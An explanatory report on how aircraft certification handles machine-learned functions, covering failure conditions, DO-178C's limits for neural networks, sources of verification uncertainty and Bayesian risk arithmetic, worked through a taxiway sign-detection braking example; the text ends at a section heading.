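# Verification Uncertainty and Risk in the Assurance of Aircraft Machine-Learning Systems

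## How aircraft systems are certified and what machine learning changes

Before an aviation authority approves an aircraft system, its developer must show that the system is acceptably safe. Much of the evidence comes from verification, which consists of tests, analyses and reviews that compare the system's behaviour with its requirements. *Verification uncertainty* is uncertainty about whether a verification activity would have revealed a shortfall in a system's behaviour if one existed. This uncertainty is a particular problem for functions that a computer has learnt from examples, such as spotting a sign in a camera image, because no test or analysis reveals every input on which such a function goes wrong. Engineers can still estimate and reduce the resulting risk.

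The existing certification method was developed for hardware that can fail and software that people write line by line. Much of it applies unchanged to learned functions, but a few of its central arguments do not.

### From failure condition to safety target

Certification starts from the *failure conditions* that could occur on an aircraft. A failure condition is an aircraft-level state with harmful effects that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives guidance on finding and grading failure conditions in large aeroplanes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Developers may propose another method if they can justify it.

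Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and determine what happens if each one stops or works incorrectly. They do this before the detailed design exists, so the results do not depend on whether a relay, a program or a neural network will perform the function. Under the FAA's 2011 guidance for small aeroplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E*, they also look for failure conditions that arise when a system responds normally to an unusual external factor, with nothing broken. This matters more for learned functions, because they typically fail on unusual inputs while all the equipment is working.

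Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, uses the example of an emergency braking system that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. Two of its failure conditions, loss of the alert without the crew knowing and malfunction of the alert, are classified as minor because the pilots are already looking for the signs and the alert is an extra layer of protection. If the crew relied on the system alone, the same network with the same faults could have to meet a much stricter requirement.

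The severity of a failure condition determines its *quantitative safety objective* and its *development assurance level* (DAL). The safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of the condition. The FAA expresses it per flight hour, as the expected number of occurrences over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The DAL is a letter from A to E that indicates how rigorous development must be. The table gives both for large aeroplanes. The probabilities come from the FAA, and the DALs are those that the software standard DO-178C matches to each severity, as described in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022).

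| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ ("probable") | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ ("remote") | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ ("extremely remote") | B |
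| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ ("extremely improbable") | A |

These figures are orders of magnitude, and the FAA treats them as aids to engineering judgement. A calculation that meets the figure is some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. Developers need not calculate anything for minor conditions. For catastrophic conditions, they must also show that no single failure can cause the condition, whatever the probability of that failure. The letter can also depend on more than severity. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers may take account of protections in the system's architecture when they assign it.

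The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in ten million hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the overall rate.

Small aircraft have different figures because the same kind of calculation starts from a worse accident record. For single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds, the FAA began with about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in restricted visibility. It attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, assumed ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and arrived at 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for each, which is a thousand times looser than the airliner figure. The level for the primary system's software also drops, from A to C. Commuter aircraft, at the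 other end of the small-aeroplane range, must meet 10⁻⁹ and level A, as airliners do.

Engineers then divide each objective among the parts of the system. They draw a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to produce the failure condition, and check that the probabilities allocated to the components do not add up to more than the objective. Pai points out that in conventional systems, engineers allocate these probabilities only to hardware.

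### Why software gets a level and no failure rate

Hardware can fail at random. One pump seizes early while an identical pump runs for years, so engineers can count failures and work out a rate. Software does not wear out. Its errors are *systematic*, meaning that they are present in every copy from the start and produce the same wrong result whenever the conditions that trigger them recur. Engineers can find and remove these errors from a simple system by testing every case, but the FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can enumerate all its states or because it would need an impractical number of tests. Instead of a failure probability, the FAA asks for development assurance, which consists of planned activities that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. Developers must apply more rigour when the possible effect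 of an error is worse.

DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, turns this idea into objectives for software. It contains little explanation of why meeting those objectives should make software safe. Holloway reconstructed the unstated argument in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*. A separate safety process has already determined the requirements and the software level. Under the assumption that those requirements include everything necessary for safety, software that meets them is safe, so developers who follow DO-178C have to demonstrate only that the software is correct. Holloway notes that correctness does not imply safety in general. It does here because of that assumption, so the whole argument depends on someone being able to write down the requirements completely.

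To demonstrate correctness, developers refine the requirements allocated to the software into high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from. They keep trace links in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it implements, and any requirement to its code and tests. Reviewers check each step against the one above, and testers derive their tests from the requirements, never from the code.

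A last check asks whether those tests were thorough. Structural coverage analysis measures which parts of the code the tests exercised. Take a program that sounds a warning if the aircraft is low and the landing gear is up:

- At level C every statement must run at least once, and a single test in which the warning sounds is enough.
- At level B every decision must also come out both ways, which takes a second test in which the warning stays silent.
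- At level A the developer must show that each condition affects the outcome independently. That takes three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

Level D requires no structural coverage.

This analysis identifies code that no requirements-based test has reached, and Holloway stresses that it is not itself a kind of testing. Such code may point to a missing test or a missing requirement. It may also be code that nobody asked for, which is how the method detects *unintended function*. The committee behind the standard set the thresholds by judgement. It "deemed satisfactory" statement coverage at level C, and it settled the rule for level A as a compromise, after experience on three aircraft programmes. The procedure does not yield a probability that the software contains an error.

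### What a learned function consists of

A *machine-learnt model* is a mathematical rule that an algorithm constructs from data and that turns an input into a response. In supervised learning, which covers most of the aircraft functions under study, the data are examples labelled with the correct response, such as pictures of taxiways labelled with the signs they contain. A neural network is a type of model that passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. The strengths of the connections between the units, called *weights*, determine the response. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's responses match those in the examples closely enough.

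*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three sets of data. Developers use training data to build the model and the confusingly named validation data to tune it. They keep back test data to evaluate the finished model on examples that played no part in making it. A *static* model's weights and structure do not change after that, so it does not learn in flight. To improve it, its owners train a new model and install that in its place.

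A *machine-learnt component* is the hardware and software that run one or more trained models, along with the processing before and after them. In Pai's braking system, a forward-facing camera supplies video, and pre-processing turns it into images of the kind used to train the network. The network classifies each image as containing a sign or not. Post-processing collects twelve of these results and confirms a sign only if enough of them are positive. The component includes the pre-processing, the network and the post-processing, but not the camera or the conventional controller that alerts the crew.

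The requirements for a model must also state which inputs it is for. Engineers design a function for a specified range of inputs and operating conditions, called its *operational design domain* (ODD). They describe the ODD with parameters, which for a sign detector might include viewing distance, taxiing speed, daylight and weather. Pai counts it a key requirement that the developer also establish how often the various inputs occur. The model's error rate in operation depends partly on these frequencies.

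### How a deterministic model can have an error rate

A static model is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same response. If it misreads an image once, it will misread an identical image every time. Its mistakes are systematic, like programming errors, so the reasoning behind DO-178C would seem to rule out assigning it a failure probability.

Delseny and colleagues, on the other hand, call machine learning "fundamentally stochastic" and conventional algorithms essentially deterministic. The two positions can be reconciled because chance affects which training data developers sample and which inputs the system receives in service, but not the output a finished model produces for a given input.

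Pai makes use of the second of these chances. The aircraft does not choose what its camera sees. Each possible input *x* turns up with some relative frequency P(*x*), and the model's response to it is either right or wrong. Let *w*(*x*) equal 1 if the response is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then:

P(wrong response) = Σ *w*(*x*) · P(*x*), summed over all possible inputs

The error rate is the share of inputs met in service that the model gets wrong. Suppose a sign detector fails only when a low sun is directly behind the sign. If that happens at one sign in 2,000 at one airport and one in 50 at another, the same network has an error rate of 0.05 per cent at the first and 2 per cent at the second. The error rate therefore depends on both the model and its surroundings, and an estimate made for one pattern of use does not transfer to another without new evidence.

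The formula applies equally to conventional programs and machine learning. Programmers correct the errors that testers find in conventional code, aiming to leave no known errors. Developers of a trained model, by contrast, expect it to respond wrongly to some unseen inputs, because the training examples were only a sample and nobody knows the exact function the model is supposed to imitate. *Generalisation error* is how far the model's responses to unseen inputs deviate from the required ones. It cannot be computed exactly, but statistical theory can bound it with a stated confidence. Pai therefore expects regulators to require a quantitative safety objective as well as a DAL for machine-learnt components, which would depart from the practice for software.

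### Where the DO-178C argument breaks

Dmitriev and colleagues examined which DO-178C objectives a static neural network can meet. They proposed that developers train the network beforehand and give it to the software team as a set of low-level requirements. A trained network amounts to a list of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, so a programmer can write code directly from it and check the code against it.

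The proposal also shows where tracing stops. The code can be traced to the network, but the network's weights cannot be traced to a requirement such as "detect a No Entry sign". A training algorithm set all the weights together, and nobody can identify which ones implement the requirement. A reviewer can read every weight and still not know whether the network is accurate or even consistent with its purpose. Dmitriev and colleagues considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits for simpler parameters. They rejected the idea because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they judge impossible for a large network.

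Structural coverage, by contrast, fails because it is too easy to achieve. The code of a neural network consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, with hardly any branches, so every input passes through nearly all of it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly picked test input exercised 100 per cent of the code. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective and learn almost nothing about whether the tests are complete. Researchers have tried to devise a substitute, such as requiring that the tests activate every unit in the network, but Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, considers that measure easy to satisfy too, and not very meaningful.

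Coverage analysis can't reveal unintended functions in a neural network the way it does in an ordinary program. In an ordinary program, an unintended function has its own lines of code, which requirements-based tests leave unexecuted. In a network, every test executes all the code. If a sign detector has come to depend on the strip of grass around the signs in its training images, that dependence is spread over the same weights that detect the signs, and the coverage report still shows full coverage.

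Goodloe considers the missing specification the deeper problem. Engineers can say what counts as wrong behaviour only if they can state precisely what the right behaviour is, and for perception tasks they often cannot. For example, developers of a bird classifier have no definition of a hummingbird in terms of pixels to test it against, only a large set of labelled pictures. Without a specification, the assumption that Holloway found underlying DO-178C no longer holds. This problem does not affect every learned function. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so when they train a network for the task, they can still write down properties it must satisfy and test for them. The conventional argument is weakest for cameras and other perception tasks, where developers most want to use machine learning.

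How much this matters in practice depends on the level. Planning, configuration management and quality assurance work the same way for a network as for any other software. Dmitriev and colleagues found that a developer can satisfy every applicable objective at level D, since DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level and does not require structural coverage. This result is useful for low-criticality products, but it owes more to how little the standard requires at level D than to any insight into the network. The difficulties start at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt to meet the level C objectives with a network that reads airport signs. The paper reports that it was practically infeasible to identify which requirements the network itself had introduced, and that there was no relevant metric for coverage of the low-level requirements. Statement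 coverage was left out because it would not have been representative.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

Delseny and colleagues point out that data determine the behaviour of a learned function, yet the existing standards have no objectives for collecting data or training on them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this gap in two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its test case. The second, on detecting other aircraft by camera, ended in May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on both. The projects developed the idea of *learning assurance*, the planned activities that give justified confidence in a function obtained by training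 on data. They also extended the V of conventional development, which runs down from requirements to implementation and back up through verification, into a W. On the first downstroke, developers set the requirements, assemble the data, and choose the metrics and candidate models before they train anything. On the upstroke that follows, they evaluate a single trained model on the test data to learn how well it generalises and in which cases it fails, and pass the findings to the safety assessment. Using the test data repeatedly to choose between models can invalidate any guarantee drawn from them, so Cima and colleagues want this use carefully controlled.

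On the second downstroke, developers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer. On the final upstroke, they verify that the converted model has kept its performance and meets time and memory limits. An independent check then confirms that they used the data properly throughout and that the data matched the requirements. The requirements at the top left of the W and their verification at the top right remain part of conventional system development. EASA's later guidance and the draft industry standard ED-324 keep the W shape, but according to *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), both are limited to minor and major failure conditions.

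## What verification uncertainty is and how it becomes a risk

A developer can complete every step of the W-shaped process and still install a network with a flaw that no step revealed. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, quote EASA's definition of learning assurance, which calls for "an adequate level of confidence" that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process. Adequate confidence is less than certainty, so the aircraft may fly with an undetected error.

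### What the term covers

*Verification uncertainty* does not appear to be an established term in aviation. Here it means uncertainty about whether a verification activity would have revealed a shortfall if one existed. This definition combines ideas that several groups have published separately.

A learned function has a *behavioural shortfall* when it does not behave as its requirements or intended use demand. Cofer (2023) gives an example from a Boeing collision-avoidance neural network, which Cofer and two colleagues examined with Marabou, a program that checks mathematical properties of networks. The aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Had the team analysed only intruders flying in the same direction, they would have missed this shortfall.

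A single wrong answer does not amount to a shortfall. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023) makes a similar distinction for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. A network estimates from camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and conventional software does the steering. Any difference between the estimate and the true distance is an error, but it may count as a failure only when it exceeds a specified bound. A practical network is almost certain to make some error somewhere, so the arithmetic below concerns the chance that there is a condition, such as low sun behind a sign, in which the network goes wrong more often than its requirements allow.

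The closest published idea to verification uncertainty is *assurance uncertainty*. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) defines it as a lack of knowledge, and therefore of confidence, about whether a safety argument is complete and valid. Assurance uncertainty is broader than verification uncertainty because it includes doubt about whether the argument makes the right overall claim and whether that claim will stay true over time.

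The idea of treating such doubt as a risk to manage has other origins. For unmanned aircraft, Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) count the uncertainty of verification, along with its cost and duration, as a key factor in deciding whether to address a hazard through the aircraft's design or through how people operate it. Under United States Air Force (USAF) airworthiness guidance, engineers who cannot meet a certification criterion must determine the resulting risk. The USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness adds that the usual software tests and analyses may not fully verify some complex functions. An unmet criterion is a visible gap, but verification uncertainty also applies when the developer has met every criterion and the evidence looks good.

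### Model confidence and hardware failure are different things

Verification uncertainty concerns the tests and analyses that the developer carried out before delivery, and it stays the same whatever the camera sees. It differs from the score that a classifier usually attaches to its answer for each image, such as 0.97 for "No Entry sign". The aircraft can use that score in flight, for instance to ignore doubtful detections.

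A high score is also weak evidence that the network is right. Burton and Herd warn that scores may not match the probability of a correct answer, because projects often do not meet the statistical conditions that learning theory assumes. The scores become less reliable when inputs differ from the training data, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, calls "exactly where an independent check is needed most". For example, a network trained without images of snow-covered signs may misidentify one and still give its answer a high score.

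Random hardware failure usually affects one unit at a time, whereas a shortfall in a network, like any systematic error, is present on every aircraft that carries the network. Installing a second copy as a backup therefore doesn't protect against it. The nuclear industry has the same problem with digital control equipment. According to *GURU*, operating experience suggests that software faults shared by all identical copies are the main cause of simultaneous failures. The established defence there is to use different designs.

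Flying longer makes an existing shortfall more likely to appear but does not affect whether one exists. An engineer can reduce the uncertainty about whether a shortfall exists by gathering better evidence, without changing anything on the aircraft.

### How a shortfall escapes

Burton and Herd trace the uncertainty in machine-learning assurance to three sources: the task and its range of inputs, the data, and the model itself. They write mainly about road vehicles, with pedestrian recognition as an example, but their scheme fits aircraft well. For each source, verification can miss a shortfall in at least two ways.

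The range of inputs and the task come first because everything else depends on how engineers describe them. Testers compare behaviour with requirements, so they don't look for a fault that no requirement rules out. Burton and Herd use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write down. They attribute it to unpredictable surroundings, complex systems, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. A pilot who sees a No Entry sign half hidden by a parked truck will stop without needing a written rule for that case. A sign detector whose requirements cover only distance, speed and weather may pass all its tests and still miss the sign.

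The description of the ODD can be incomplete in the same way. Agogino and colleagues point out that a dataset can cover every listed parameter and still be incomplete, because the developer may not have identified all the parameters that matter. If nobody thought of parked trucks, the coverage figures will not show that they are missing. Ashmore, a fellow of the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommends going through a list of cases and asking how the training data represent each one and how verification deals with it. He concedes that these questions can be hard to answer with confidence, partly because collecting data on some system failures may be difficult or even unethical.

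A shortfall can also go unnoticed when engineers turn a requirement into something they can measure, because the usual metrics for supervised learning are averages over a dataset. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, of which 20 show a sign with low sun behind it. The detector gets all 20 wrong and misreads 30 of the others. Its error rate is 0.5 per cent, so it meets a requirement of at most 1 per cent despite failing on every image with low sun behind the sign. Engineers could find the problem by splitting the test results by sun position, but only if they suspected that sun position mattered.

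Errors can also escape verification because of gaps in the data. Nobody knows the exact distribution of inputs that a network will meet in service, so developers use the test data as a stand-in for it, as Agogino and colleagues explain. For example, a team might photograph signs at two airports over one summer and split the pictures at random into training and test sets. The test images play no part in training, as good practice requires, but neither set contains any snow, so even a perfect test score gives no information about how the network performs in snow.

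Developers often balance a dataset so that rare cases appear about as often as common ones, which helps prevent the network from favouring the common answer. Agogino and colleagues note that a balanced set drawn from an unbalanced world is biased by definition. Without correction, an error rate measured on such a set is not a valid estimate of the error rate in service. Burton and Herd call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates the *assurance gap*. Their simplest estimate weights every sampled input equally, although some inputs may be far more common in operation than others.

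Wrong labels can also make test results misleading. Burton and Herd warn that manual labelling can have a high error rate and that unconscious bias can concentrate the mistakes in particular kinds of input. Scattered mistakes mostly make a good network look worse than it is, which will prompt someone to investigate. The dangerous mistakes are those the network shares. If the people labelling the images overlooked signs in strong glare, the network has learnt to overlook them too, and the test will count the missed signs as correct results. Computer-generated images avoid much of this problem because the program can record where it draws each sign, but the developer must then show that the artificial glare looks enough like real glare.

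The last group of escape routes concerns the model and the means of examining it. Testing covers only a sample of the inputs, and a neural network's behaviour between two samples may be hard to predict. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can cover every input in a region. But according to Burton and Herd, it scales poorly, and engineers can realistically apply it only to a small part of the input space or to a simplified version of it. For example, a proof might show that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph never alter the model's answer. The proof would not apply if the sun moved behind the sign, because that changes the pixels much more.

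Simplifying a system for formal verification can also create risk. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) cites a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose developers used proof tools to check that its alerts were consistent. The guidance requires developers to demonstrate that the formal model is valid, because such models rest on assumptions about the network and its surroundings. If an assumption is wrong, the aircraft may be unsafe even if the proof is sound.

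Finally, the network installed on the aircraft may differ from the one the developer tested. To fit the model onto the aircraft's small computer, developers may remove connections to save memory or use less precise numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the training computer and the one on the aircraft can also introduce subtle discrepancies. A score of 0.501 on the training computer might come out as 0.499 on the aircraft, and if the threshold is 0.5, the sign goes undetected. They also report that engineers have to check whether the installed model matches the trained one after integrating the hardware and software, because examining the pieces individually can't show this. Test results from before the conversion are evidence about the installed network only to the extent that this check shows the two models match.

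### From uncertainty to risk

Burton and Herd use Knight's 1921 distinction between decisions under risk, where people know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and decisions under uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not their probabilities. They see safety assurance as an effort to make decisions under risk possible wherever certainty cannot be achieved.

For a hidden shortfall, that means breaking the path to harm into factors that engineers can estimate separately:

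Expected rate of the harmful effect = *p* × *m* × *f* × *u*

Here *p* is the chance that the shortfall exists, and *m* is the chance that verification misses it if it exists. *f* is how often flights meet the condition that triggers it, and *u* is the chance that nothing else stops the effect. Severity enters separately because it determines the highest rate that regulators accept. Engineers would repeat the calculation for each shortfall they can name, add up the results for those with the same effect, and make some allowance for the ones they can't name. The *remaining risk* is the risk left after they have counted every measure.

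The three kinds of protective measure affect different factors.

| Factor | Design measures | Runtime monitors and backups | Operating limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, shortfall exists | Reduce it, for example by simplifying the task | No effect | Reduce it if they exclude the conditions where the network is weak |
| *m*, verification misses it | Reduce it if the new design is easier to analyse | No effect | Reduce it if a narrower ODD permits more thorough testing |
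| *f*, flights meet the trigger | Sometimes reduce it, as a sunshade on the camera would | No effect | Main effect |
| *u*, nothing else stops the effect | Reduce it by adding a different sensor or method | Main effect | Reduce it if they require the crew to cross-check |
| Severity | Reduce it by giving the function less authority | Reduce it if the backup leaves the aircraft in a safer state | Reduce it by keeping the function out of dangerous phases of flight |

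The entries for monitors say "no effect" because a monitor does not correct the network's flaws. It may still protect against shortfalls that nobody has identified, which is why *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (2022) proposes in-flight monitoring and safety guards to complement verification done before flight.

The value of *u* should reflect how often the monitor fails in the same conditions that make the network fail, rather than the monitor's average success rate. If glare blinds the only camera, for example, both may fail together. Burton and Herd add that it is hard to measure how well a detector of unfamiliar inputs works, since such inputs are rare and hard to define.

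The other mistake is to count a protection twice. In Pai's taxiing example, the alert's target is already looser because the pilots also look out for signs. An engineer who then multiplies by the chance that the pilots miss the sign is using their lookout both to relax the target and to meet it.

### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines *p* and *m* into the chance that the shortfall exists given that verification finished without finding anything.

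Suppose engineers put the chance of a particular shortfall at 10 per cent before testing, and their tests detect it 80 per cent of the time when it is present. Out of 1,000 such projects, 100 have the shortfall, and the tests miss it in 20 of them. The other 900 projects also pass, assuming the tests raise no false alarms. Of the 920 projects that pass, 20 have the shortfall, or about 2.2 per cent.

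Now suppose the tests would reveal the shortfall only 30 per cent of the time. They miss it in 70 projects, there are 970 clean results, and about 7.2 per cent of them conceal a shortfall. In general:

P(shortfall, given a clean result) = *p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

Neither test report lists any failures, but the chance of a hidden shortfall is more than three times as high after the weaker tests, and only slightly below the 10 per cent that the engineers started with.

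A second activity helps only if it can detect a shortfall that the tests miss. If the tests reveal the shortfall 80 per cent of the time and an added analysis independently reveals it 30 per cent of the time, *m* falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the remaining chance of a shortfall falls from about 2.2 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. If the analysis uses the same images and the same faulty labels as the tests, it will mostly miss what they missed, and the chance will stay close to 2.2 per cent.

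When an activity reveals a shortfall, developers usually change the model or its training, and the calculation has to start again. Retraining can alter every weight, so earlier clean results may not hold for the retrained network. Burton and Herd therefore require evidence that improving one property does not make another unacceptably worse.

Asaadi and colleagues apply the same rule to a quantity instead of a yes-or-no question. Engineers begin by assigning probabilities to the possible values of a performance measure, such as the error in the estimated distance from the centreline. They then weight each probability by how well that value explains the evidence, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The result gives a best estimate and the uncertainty around it. For the taxiing network, the team used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that assigns probabilities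 to whole curves, so they didn't have to choose a formula for the error in advance.

The sign detector that fails when a low sun is directly behind the sign shows how verification uncertainty becomes a risk. Pai assumes two No Entry signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. At an airport where the sun is behind one sign in 50, a detector with this shortfall would miss 0.04 signs per flight, or 0.01 per flight hour. The limit for a minor failure condition is about 0.001 per flight hour. With no monitor, a 7.2 per cent chance that the shortfall exists gives an expected rate of 0.00072 missed signs per flight hour, and a 2.2 per cent chance gives 0.00022, both within the limit.

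At an airport where the sun is behind only one sign in 2,000, the rate would be 0.00025 per flight hour even if the shortfall certainly existed. This shortfall alone would therefore not break the limit, whatever the values of *p* and *m*.

However, the figure of 0.00072 is an average that no aircraft will ever experience. Either the whole fleet has the shortfall and misses signs at ten times the permitted rate, or it has no such shortfall and misses none for this reason. An average suits hardware because chance failures in individual units even out across a large fleet, but this shortfall would affect every aircraft. For a severe failure condition, a 7 per cent chance of the entire fleet being far over the limit would be a poor basis for approval, whatever the average.

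### Whether the numbers are only guesses

Nobody has a record of 1,000 comparable aircraft networks showing how many had a hidden shortfall. A critic can therefore say that the 10 per cent and the 80 per cent are both guesses, and that Bayes' rule merely combines them into a third guess that looks more precise.

Burton and Herd accept much of this. Methods that calculate confidence in a safety argument need reliable confidence values as inputs, and they consider those inputs to be open to subjective judgement themselves. To show where numbers run out, they use four levels of uncertainty that Dow set out in 2012. Take a test in which a detector misreads 3 of 10,000 images:

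- At level 1, the uncertainty is in the world, such as which scenes happened to occur on the day.
- At level 2, it concerns the strength of belief in the result, which a confidence interval around the 3 in 10,000 can express.
- At level 3, it concerns whether the evidence is complete, for instance whether the images cover the ODD.
- At level 4, people cannot assume that they understand how the scene affects the network at all. The most they can do is rank their knowledge subjectively.

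Collecting another 90,000 images at the same two airports would narrow the interval at level 2 but would not affect levels 3 and 4, where most of the escape routes are. The critic is right about this, and a precise-looking value of *m* is misleading if it comes from test statistics alone.

The calculation can still be useful with rough inputs, because engineers can run it over a range.

| Chance of a shortfall before verification | After a clean result from tests that reveal it 80% of the time | After a clean result from tests that reveal it 30% of the time |
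|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 41.2% |

The answers span a factor of about 200, but engineers often don't need the exact value. At the airport with the sun behind one sign in 50, the expected rate stays within the limit as long as the chance of a hidden shortfall is below 10 per cent. The stronger tests keep that chance below 10 per cent for any starting estimate under about 36 per cent, while the weaker tests do so only for starting estimates under about 14 per cent. People who would never agree on an exact starting estimate may well agree that it is under 36 per cent, and if they can't, they have learnt that the decision depends on something they don't know.

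The range also separates disagreement about the initial odds of a shortfall from disagreement about how much the tests change them. A clean result multiplies the odds of a shortfall by *m*, whatever those odds were. An optimist and a pessimist who accept the same *m* therefore agree on how much the tests achieved, even though they end up with different odds. Developers can partly test *m* by training a network with a known flaw and seeing whether their tests find it. This will somewhat overstate how well the tests work, since people plant the flaws they can think of. Sample-size bounds also help when the data are representative.

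Another reply is to choose pessimistic inputs. The chance of a hidden shortfall rises with *p* and with *m*, so using the highest value of each that anyone seriously defends gives an upper bound. In the extreme case, an assessor sets *p* to 1 and checks whether the aircraft would be safe with the shortfall. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe follows the same logic.

Assuming the worst about an expert's doubt can greatly raise the bound on a network's error probability. Suppose an expert says only that they are 90 per cent sure a network errs on fewer than one input in 10,000. The most pessimistic reading is that there is a 10 per cent chance the network always fails, which makes the bound 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1. Almost all of that figure comes from the expert's doubt. Tests without failures quickly rule out a network that always fails and so lower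 the bound, but near the strictest safety targets even a tiny doubt of this kind dominates the result.

When engineers lack the evidence to give even a range, they can rank the uncertainty in words. Burton and Herd use a four-step scale from Bradley and Drechsler: certainty, mild uncertainty, severe uncertainty and ignorance. Uncertainty is mild if people know enough to make a precise judgement, severe if they know enough only for a partial or imprecise one, and amounts to ignorance if they can't judge at all. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) asks that the safety case for a system using AI include the uncertainty around any attempt to quantify its risks, which leaves room for such judgements.

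Ranking uncertainties with ratings such as "severe" and "mild" can show a panel where to focus effort, but it can't show that a system meets a numerical target such as 10⁻³, because the ratings can't be multiplied. In their pedestrian example, Burton and Herd rate the uncertainty as potentially severe, possibly even ignorance, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. One of their remedies is to change the task so that the system has to detect every obstacle, human or not.

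## Deriving a model's required performance from the aircraft's safety target

A detector that misses one sign image in ten may meet its requirements on one aircraft and fall short of them on another, so engineers have to derive the required performance from the safety objective of the function the model serves. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks developers to convert a model's performance metrics, with a margin for statistical error, into a probability of failure, and then to analyse how post-processing changes that probability. Pai points out that the guidance does not explain how to get from a safety objective to a performance figure for the model, and demonstrates one method on the emergency braking system that recognises No Entry signs. *AI Safety* (2025), a European Rotorcraft Forum paper, addresses the same EASA request by linking the metrics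 of a two-class classifier directly to its failure mode.

### The braking system and its twelve images

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) first assessed this system's safety in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, and Pai adapted and corrected their assessment. The system protects against two events: entering a prohibited area, such as a one-way taxiway from the wrong end, and rolling onto a surface not meant for aircraft, such as a road that crosses the taxiway.

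When the machine-learnt component confirms a sign, it passes the result to a conventional braking controller. The controller can alert the crew through the flight warning system or send a signal to the brakes. Pai analyses only the alert.

The component bases each decision on twelve successive image results, called the *detection vector*. The number comes from the 2024 study and depends on the aircraft's stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres per second. It travels 46 metres during a pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The detector must pick up signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the decision. To collect twelve results in that time, the network must process about ten images per second.

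### From the alert to the component

Malfunction of the alert is a minor failure condition, so its objective is 10⁻³ per flight hour. The alert malfunctions if it is given when there is no sign or is missing when there is one. Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the function. Pai reclassifies it as a malfunction because the network can fail to detect a sign while all the equipment is on and working.

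Pai's fault tree traces the malfunction back through the flight warning system to the braking controller, and then to the component's failure to confirm a sign. Pai follows recommended practice by leaving out logic errors in conventional software, but departs from it by including the network's wrong responses, to which Pai can assign an error rate.

Pai keeps the 2024 study's budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. This is a tenth of the total allowance for a four-hour flight, which is 4 × 10⁻³ at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. An aircraft encounters two No Entry signs on an average flight, so the budget per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴.

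Pai describes this last figure, 2 × 10⁻⁴, as a limit per flight, or per taxi operation. However, dividing a flight's budget by its number of signs gives a limit per sign, and the formula Pai then uses also describes a single sign. If the limit applied to a whole flight, each of the two signs would be allowed only 10⁻⁴. Pai's final values satisfy both readings, but a developer with less margin would have to determine which one applies.

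### From one sign to one image

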